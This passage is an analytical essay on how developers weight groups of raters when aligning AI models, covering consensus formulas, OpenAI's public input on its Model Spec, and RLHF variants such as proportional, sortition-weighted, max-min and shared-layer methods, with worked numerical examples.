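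Konya and colleagues admit that their measure takes no account of group size and depends entirely on the least agreeable group. They propose a more general formula, in which a statement's score is a weighted average of the groups' rates of agreement. Each group's weight is

s^β × e^(α(b − a))

where *s* is the group's share of the population, *a* is its rate of agreement, *b* is the lowest rate in any group, and *e* is the constant 2.718. The number β sets how much size matters, and α sets how much extra weight goes to the groups that agree least. Applied to the two mirror-image statements, with groups of 65% and 35%, the formula gives these scores:

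| α | β | How the groups count | 95% in large group, 60% in small | 60% in large group, 95% in small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | In proportion to size | 83% | 72% |
| 0 | ½ | By the square root of size | 80% | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | Equally | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 5 | 0 | Equally, with extra weight for the reluctant group | 65% | 65% |
| Very large | 0 | Only the least favourable group | 60% | 60% |

The second row uses the weights that Penrose proposed for delegates. The formula doesn't determine which row to choose, and Konya and colleagues call that an open question whose answer may vary with the situation. The formula is useful in practice because an organiser could calculate all five rankings before choosing the weights. If the same statements came out on top each time, the choice would not matter.

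### A list that gives each group its share

GAC and the max-min rule both look for statements that everyone can accept. Another of OpenAI's ten teams, based mainly at Harvard, developed a way to divide a list of statements among differing opinions, as proportional elections divide seats. Revel and Pénigaud explain that if the list has room for *k* statements, no group as large as 1/*k* of the participants should all prefer the same missing statement to everything on the list. With twenty places, if 5% of participants feel strongly about the same statement, the list should include something that at least some of them like as much.

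Proportional selection would probably have kept both the common-good statement and the liberty statement, if each had enough devoted supporters. Such a list represents public opinion more accurately than one that leaves out every dispute. Recursive Public, a team led by Chatham House and the Taiwanese group vTaiwan, feared that too much emphasis on consensus would hide the range of people's views. But a proportional list makes a poor constitution, because a model trained on two contradictory principles is not taught how to choose between them.

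### OpenAI's public input on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people because it wanted to consider much broader public input in future versions. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* reported the results of a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries.

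Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, rather than voting on principles. The requests were ones where people might reasonably disagree about the best response. A second model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and on average people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers then proposed changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to the participants' preferences, and a model did the same in a separate process.

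OpenAI describes no weights for groups. It focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement to later research. Without weights, how much each country counts depends on its share of participants. About a third of participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people, for a representation ratio of about 8. Participants also had to read English, which excluded many people.

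In the automated process, OpenAI tested whether a proposed change improved agreement with the participants' rankings. Suppose a change raised agreement among the Americans by six points and lowered it among everyone else by two. If each participant counted once, average agreement would rise by about 0.7 points, and the change would look like an improvement. If responses were weighted by population, average agreement would fall by 1.7 points. OpenAI's published account does not show whether any real proposal divided the participants this way.

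These weights affected only the advice OpenAI received. Its staff reviewed the proposals against safety policy, existing product plans and risks that individual rankings could not show, such as large-scale use of a permissive rule for political manipulation. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. Moats and Ganguly had earlier quoted Marci Harris, of the civic technology organisation POPVOX, who called exercises like this "market research" unless the result is binding. That is too harsh if the public's answers change the rules, as OpenAI says some did here, but participants could not require OpenAI to adopt any proposal.

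OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. OpenAI also suggests that later work could define several sets of default behaviour, each reflecting a different perspective. This resembles the Belgian decision to give each language community its own schools, since groups with their own defaults do not need to outvote each other. Separate defaults would suit questions of tone, or of how a chatbot discusses religion with a believer, but they would not help with mass political persuasion, because the people a chatbot's user is trying to manipulate may live under another group's defaults.

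## Training on human choices: majority, proportional and equal weights

In RLHF, the method a developer uses to combine raters' choices determines how much weight a minority of raters gets, without any vote on written principles.

Suppose a model can answer a question in two ways, A and B, and 70% of raters prefer A while 30% prefer B. Each rater gains 1 when the model gives their preferred answer and 0 otherwise. If the model answers A a fraction *p* of the time, A's supporters gain *p* on average and B's supporters gain 1 − *p*. The last column of the table shows the representation ratio for B's supporters, which here means B's share of the answers divided by its supporters' share of the raters.

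| Method | How often the model answers A | Gain for A's supporters | Gain for B's supporters | Average gain | Ratio for B's supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Proportional alignment | 70% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Max-min rule | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.67 |

Standard RLHF in effect maximises the average gain, 0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. Proportional alignment sets *p* equal to the share of raters who prefer A. The max-min rule makes the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* as large as possible, which means setting both to one half. Both would still be one half if the raters split 99 to 1, because the rule ignores group size.

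### How 70% becomes 100%

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a rater picks A over B with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b), where *a* and *b* are the two answers' scores. If 70% of choices favour A, the best fit puts A's score 0.85 above B's, which is the natural logarithm of 70/30. The gap between the scores therefore reflects the size of the split. But the developer then trains the main model to produce the highest-scoring answer, so the model learns to give A whether A's lead is 0.85 or, with a split of 51 to 49, only 0.04. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, point out that a tiny shift of opinion around 50% can switch the model from always giving one answer to always giving the other.

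Developers usually soften this by adding a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour, a step known as regularisation. In theory, a penalty of strength β multiplies the original odds of answering A by (70/30)^(1/β). A penalty of 1 gives a proportional result, with A produced 70% of the time, only if the original model gave each answer half the time. If the original model gave A 20% of the time, the same penalty would produce A 37% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, a common setting, the model answers A more than 99.9% of the time in both cases.

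With more than two answers, RLHF can depart from majority rule. Kim and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, it picks the winner of a *Borda count*, a voting method in which each voter gives an answer one point for every answer they rank below it. An answer's Borda points are therefore its total wins against the other answers. In the best Bradley–Terry fit, each answer's predicted total wins equal its actual total, so answers with more Borda points get higher scores.

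Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. With two points for first place, one for second and none for third, Y averages 1.4 points per rater and X averages 1.2, so the model always gives Y, although 60% of raters rank X first. If Z had not been an option, X would have won.

Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. In an example from Kim and colleagues, 30% of raters rank the answers X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, X, Z, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X wins with 1.3 points to Y's 1.2. If the 45% pretend to prefer Z to X, X drops to 0.85 points and the model always gives Y.

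A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model so that no rival could win more than half of the comparisons against it. It works better when raters' preferences form a cycle, with X preferred to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, but when raters split 70:30 in favour of A, it also gives A every time.

### What pairwise choices hide

Kim and colleagues propose two requirements that RLHF fails. *Population-proportional alignment* guarantees every answer a minimum representation ratio above zero. This ratio is how often the model gives the answer divided by the share of raters who like it best. *Population-bounded manipulability* limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. The limit rises with the group's true share of raters, and only a group that includes all the raters can get its favourite every time.

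The groups are made up of people who like the same answer best, so nobody has to declare an identity, and someone can be in the majority on one question and the minority on the next.

A very simple method would meet both requirements perfectly. For each question, the developer would pick a rater at random and give that rater's favourite answer. Social choice theorists call this *random dictatorship*. But a developer cannot run it on ordinary RLHF data, because a pile of separate pairwise choices does not reveal how many raters like each answer best. Kim and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations:

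- In one, a third of raters rank the answers X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, X, Z, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Each answer is the favourite of one third.
- In the other, two thirds rank them X, Y, Z and one third rank them Z, Y, X. X is the favourite of two thirds, Z of one third, and Y of nobody.

In both populations, X beats Y, X beats Z and Y beats Z, each time by two to one. Any method that uses only these results must treat both populations alike and so misrepresent at least one of them. A developer could avoid the problem by asking every rater about every pair and recording who chose what, but that would cost far more.

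The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose instead uses an upper limit on the share of people who like each answer best. Those people choose the answer in every comparison, so their share can't exceed the smallest share of raters who chose it in any comparison. The algorithm gives each answer in proportion to this limit.

| Answer | Ceiling | How often the algorithm gives it | Ratio if every answer has a third | Ratio if X has two thirds and Z one third |
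|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 67% | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Y | 33% | 25% | 0.75 | No supporters |
| Z | 33% | 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The lowest ratio is 0.75 whichever population is real. A developer can calculate this guarantee in advance by dividing 1 by the sum of the ceilings. With only two answers, the ceilings of 70% and 30% add up to 100%, so the result is exactly proportional. With many answers, the guarantee can be weak. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise choices can guarantee every population a ratio above 2 divided by the number of answers, which is 0.1 for twenty answers.

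The algorithm also limits strategic voting. In the earlier example, the 45% who like Y best would get it 36% of the time by answering honestly. Lying about Z would raise that only to 45%, their true share.

Near-identical answers are a bigger problem. Suppose the model can word A in ten ways, and raters like them all equally. Each wording wins half its comparisons with the other nine and 70% of those with B, so its ceiling is 50%. Ten ceilings of 50% and one of 30% add up to 530%, so the model gives B only 6% of the time instead of 30%. This is a version of the splitting problem, with answers split instead of groups. Language models can word almost any answer in many ways, so a developer would probably have to sort answers by meaning before using the algorithm.

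### How close the trained models came

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of twenty films, and then on a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In one language test, 1,000 simulated raters had favourites among ten colours. In two others, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote rival answers for two groups of simulated raters, one making up 80% of the population and the other 20%. In the expertise test, the groups were primary-school pupils and PhD students. In the style test, one group wanted friendly answers and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

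For films, the win rate in the table is how often raters would prefer the method's choice to a random film. For the language model, it is how often they would prefer the trained model's answer to the original model's. The comparison method was RLHF for films and direct preference optimisation (DPO) for the rest. DPO is a common, simpler alternative to RLHF that trains on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

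| Test | Win rate, standard method | Lowest ratio, standard method | Win rate, proportional algorithm | Lowest ratio, proportional algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 78% | 0 | 60% | 0.49 |
| Colours | 86% | 0.00 | 62% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | 77% | 0.13 | 76% | 0.14 |
| Style | 85% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.50 |

The film result is good evidence for the theory. Every film got at least about half its proportional share, but this made the win rate much lower. Misreporting raised a group's favourite film by an average of six percentage points under RLHF, but by less than a tenth of a point under a version of the algorithm that leans slightly more towards popular answers.

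The language results are much weaker. Each question in the expertise and style tests had two competing kinds of answer, so in theory every ratio should have been 1. The worst-served group in the expertise test got 14% of its share, barely more than under DPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to noise from GPT-4.1, which they used to classify the trained model's answers. They call their findings "initial evidence" that the method works at scale, which seems fair for the colour results but too strong for the expertise test.

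Their algorithm also has a setting that gradually shifts it from proportional weighting towards the answer that a majority prefers to each alternative. A developer has to choose a point between the two, because Kim and colleagues prove that no method can always give the majority's choice and also guarantee every minority a share.

### Correcting the mix of raters

Proportional alignment reproduces the raters' opinions, which may differ from the population's. If most raters are young graduates, a perfectly proportional model will mostly reflect their opinions. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct this by choosing raters the way organisers choose a panel by lot.

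The researchers used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which people from several countries scored models' answers and gave details about themselves. The pool of 1,394 raters had not been recruited to match any one country. The researchers set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, using figures from the US Census Bureau and the Pew Research Center. Each category's share of the panel had to be within a tenth of its share of the population, so a group with 20% of the population needed between 18% and 22% of the panel. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members.

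Many different panels of 145 would qualify. The researchers' software designs a lottery among them that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This is a max-min rule for the chance of getting a seat. The researchers used the lottery in two ways:

- For the *hard panel*, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' choices.
- For the *soft panel*, they kept the whole pool and weighted each rater by his or her chance of selection.

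Suppose a pool has 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates, and a panel of 100 needs 40 graduates and 60 non-graduates. Each graduate then has a 5% chance of selection and each non-graduate has a 30% chance, so in the soft panel one non-graduate counts as much as six graduates. Both versions also give people who rated many answers no more weight than people who rated few.

Neither version changes how the developer combines the choices. Sana and colleagues trained with DPO and a penalty of 0.1, which in theory makes the model strongly favour the majority's answer. Suppose 60% of a pool but only 40% of the population prefer A, and the original model gave each answer half the time. Training on the raw pool would produce A about 98% of the time, and training on the weighted pool would produce B about 98% of the time. But if 85% of the pool and 70% of the population prefer A, the weights change almost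 nothing, and the model would almost never produce B. Representative raters can make RLHF follow the population's majority, but giving B's supporters a share of the answers requires a different rule.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained versions of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and asked each one 3,000 questions based on the 75 principles from Anthropic's public consultation. GPT-5.2 wrote the questions and ranked the answers to each one five times.

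| Comparison | How often the judge preferred the first model |
|---|---|
| Hard panel against full pool | 61.8% |
| Hard panel against PRISM's own representative US sample (230 raters) | 57.6% |
| Soft panel against full pool | 52.0% |

The soft panel's advantage over the full pool was smaller in models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. All three differences in the table are larger than chance would explain, but it is hard to tell how much of the hard panel's advantage comes from representation. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft panel's training goal is the average of the goals of all possible hard panels, so if representation were the whole explanation, the soft panel should have done about as well as the hard one. Instead, it nearly tied with the full pool.

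The hard panel also supplied only 5,737 pairs of answers, against 57,750 from the full pool. The researchers gave every model the same number of training updates, so the hard-panel model saw each pair about twenty times and the full-pool model saw each pair twice. When they retrained the hard-panel model for fewer steps, the models ranked in the same order, with slightly smaller gaps between them, which makes overtraining a less likely explanation. Their main result rests on a single draw of 145 people, and another draw could have given a better or worse result.

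Only 56 of the 145 panel members were American, and the others included raters from Britain. The panel matched the United States in religion and age, but a British Catholic pensioner may not share the views of an American one. The test also used principles that already had wide agreement, because Anthropic's researchers ranked them by group-aware consensus. It therefore measures how well a model follows shared values and provides little evidence about questions on which Americans disagree, where the mix of raters should matter most.

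### Training for the worst-served group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) took an equal-weight approach earlier. It first proves that a single reward model cannot serve groups with different preferences, because it learns an average of those preferences weighted by group size. The minimum gap between what the trained model does and what a group wants grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with 1 − *s*, where *s* is the group's share of the raters. All else being equal, this minimum is more than twice as large for a group with 30% of the raters as for one with 70%.

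An experiment with two simulated groups shows how quickly the minority disappears from the reward model. Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the ratio of majority to minority raters and measured how often the reward model predicted each group's choices correctly:

| Majority to minority | Correct for the majority | Correct for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
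| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

When the other side had twice as many raters, the reward model already predicted the minority's preferences no better than random guessing, which would be right half the time.

Their remedy has two stages. First, software sorts the raters into groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters' choices, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Second, the developer trains the main model in rounds, each time adjusting it to raise the average score of the group that scores lowest.

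In a small test, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min version produced reviews that were positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone. In the 70:30 example, no result pleases both sides, and the max-min rule can only leave them equally dissatisfied.

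The max-min rule becomes more attractive when a compromise exists. Suppose a third answer, C, would give every rater 0.6. The max-min rule would always choose C, because it gives both groups more than the 0.5 they would get from a coin toss. Standard RLHF would still choose A, with its average of 0.7. Picking a random rater's favourite would never produce C, because it is nobody's favourite.

In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters and then judged the results. When the majority was ten times the size of the minority, ordinary RLHF beat the original model 56% of the time by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The max-min version beat it 58% and 56% of the time. The test used only fifty questions, so the 11-point difference for the minority is convincing but the 2-point difference for the majority is not.

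Pairwise choices also don't show which group is worst off, because they don't put the groups' gains on a common scale. The 70:30 example assumes such a scale, on which everyone gains 1 from a favourite answer and 0 from the other. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predictions unchanged but make that group look much better off than the others. A developer therefore has to assume a common scale before applying the max-min rule, and a different assumption could change which group the rule protects.

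### Equal weight with too little data

In the max-min method, each group's reward model learns only from that group's choices. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz found in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) that this works poorly for the smallest groups. They repeated the film-review test with slightly different preferences. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. They reduced the minority's share of the data from 20% to 1%.

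The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices it learns from. If 1% of a dataset's 10,000 choices come from the minority, the minority's reward model learns from 100 choices, and its error could be about ten times as large as with all 10,000. The developer then gives the group full weight in the training goal but relies on a poor estimate of what its members want.

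Mukherjee and colleagues propose a reward model that uses everyone's choices to learn what the groups have in common. All groups share one layer of the model, and each group also has a small separate part, which represents how much that group values each shared trait. In the film test, everybody's choices help the model learn what a short review is, so the minority's own data is needed only to learn how much its members value brevity. The table gives the minority's average score under each method in the film test and in a second test on school maths problems, where the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long, step-by-step ones.

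| Minority's share of the data | Films, max-min | Films, shared layer | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

When given the groups' true preferences instead of estimates, the max-min rule scored 0.81 on films and 0.42 on maths. On films, the max-min method served the minority steadily worse as its share of the data shrank, and the shared layer recovered much of the loss. On maths, the max-min score was lowest when the minority's share was 5%, not 1%, and the shared layer did worse than the original method at 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their method as consistently better, but this is true only of the film test.

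The repair probably helps most when a group is very small and resembles the others. A shared layer learns mainly from the majority, so it may miss a trait that only the minority cares about. A group with enough data of its own may do better with a separate reward model. That would fit the maths results at 15% and 20%.

Equal weight in the training goal therefore needs enough data from each group. Suppose 55% of a small group prefers B. If a developer collects 100 choices from the group, most of them will favour A about 13% of the time by chance, and the max-min rule would then protect a preference the group doesn't have. With 3,000 choices this would almost never happen. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the number of choices needed to reliably identify the worst-off group also grows roughly with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap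 multiplies the number by about sixteen.

The more direct solution is to recruit more raters from small groups. A developer can collect equal numbers of choices from every group and still weight them by population afterwards, just as pollsters oversample minorities and then weight their answers down. Equal samples are useful under any of the three methods, since proportional alignment also requires an estimate of what small groups think. A bad estimate does more harm under the max-min rule, because the estimate for one small group can shape the whole model.

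### Whether a lottery between answers is representation

A parliament with 70 seats for one party and 30 for another lets both sides speak in every debate. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time gives each user one answer, and the user may never learn that there was another. If 70% of users prefer A and 30% prefer B, as the raters did, always answering A pleases 70% of users. Answering A 70% of the time reflects the overall split in preferences more accurately but pleases only 58%, because 21% of conversations give B to someone who wanted A and another 21% give A to someone who wanted B.

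Drawing lots is a reasonable way to settle matters of taste, where either answer would be acceptable, but a bad way to settle facts. If 30% of raters believe a false claim, a model that repeats it 30% of the time misleads people at random. Drawing lots is even worse for safety. Suppose 70% of raters want a model to refuse a request for dangerous instructions and 30% want it to comply. The minority's preference would usually prevail, because a user who asks five times has an 83% chance of getting the instructions at least once.

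A fairer test might cover many questions instead of one. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply temporal fairness, the balancing of people's interests over a series of decisions, to AI systems. In one version, a group that makes up 30% of the people affected should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions. Standard RLHF fails this test if the same 30% loses every time, but a model can pass it without choosing answers at random. On ten questions with the same 70:30 split, it could consistently follow the minority on three and the majority on seven.

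That would also let the minority win on the questions that matter most to it. Suppose there are ten questions, each worth 1 to every majority member. Three of them are worth 3 each to every minority member, and the other seven are worth 1. A 70:30 lottery on every question gives a minority member 4.8 out of a possible 16 on average. Following the minority on those three questions and the majority on the rest gives a minority member 9, and a majority member gets 7 out of 10 either way. Bachmann and colleagues agree that such a system should ideally take account of how strongly people are affected. In practice, as defenders of equal votes point out, every group has reason to exaggerate its stakes. Someone also has to decide what counts as one question, and a developer who chose the list could easily give the minority three questions that hardly matter.

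Kim and colleagues describe two alternatives to matching the population's distribution of answers, both taken from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and others. In *steerable pluralism*, the model adapts to a particular user or group, and in *Overton pluralism*, it presents the range of reasonable answers.

If the model knows what the user prefers, adapting gives everyone in the 70:30 example a gain of 1. If it has to guess, it must be right more than 70% of the time to please more people than a model that always answers A. Members of the minority would gain even if the model often guessed wrong, since one that always answers A gives them nothing. But a guess based on someone's accent or religion would make the mistake Mansbridge warned about, assuming that everyone in a group thinks alike. Asking the user is safer. Like the separate defaults OpenAI has suggested, adapting does nothing for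 people outside the conversation, so it suits a question about organising a wedding much better than one about pressuring a relative into lending money.

Presenting several views is closest to what a parliament does, because supporters of A and B each see their own answer and the arguments for it. It suits political and moral questions. A developer must still decide which views are reasonable enough to include and whether to give them equal or proportional space. The approach also works only when the model's job is to inform. A model that acts for a user must choose one option, for example whether or not to report a suspicious payment.
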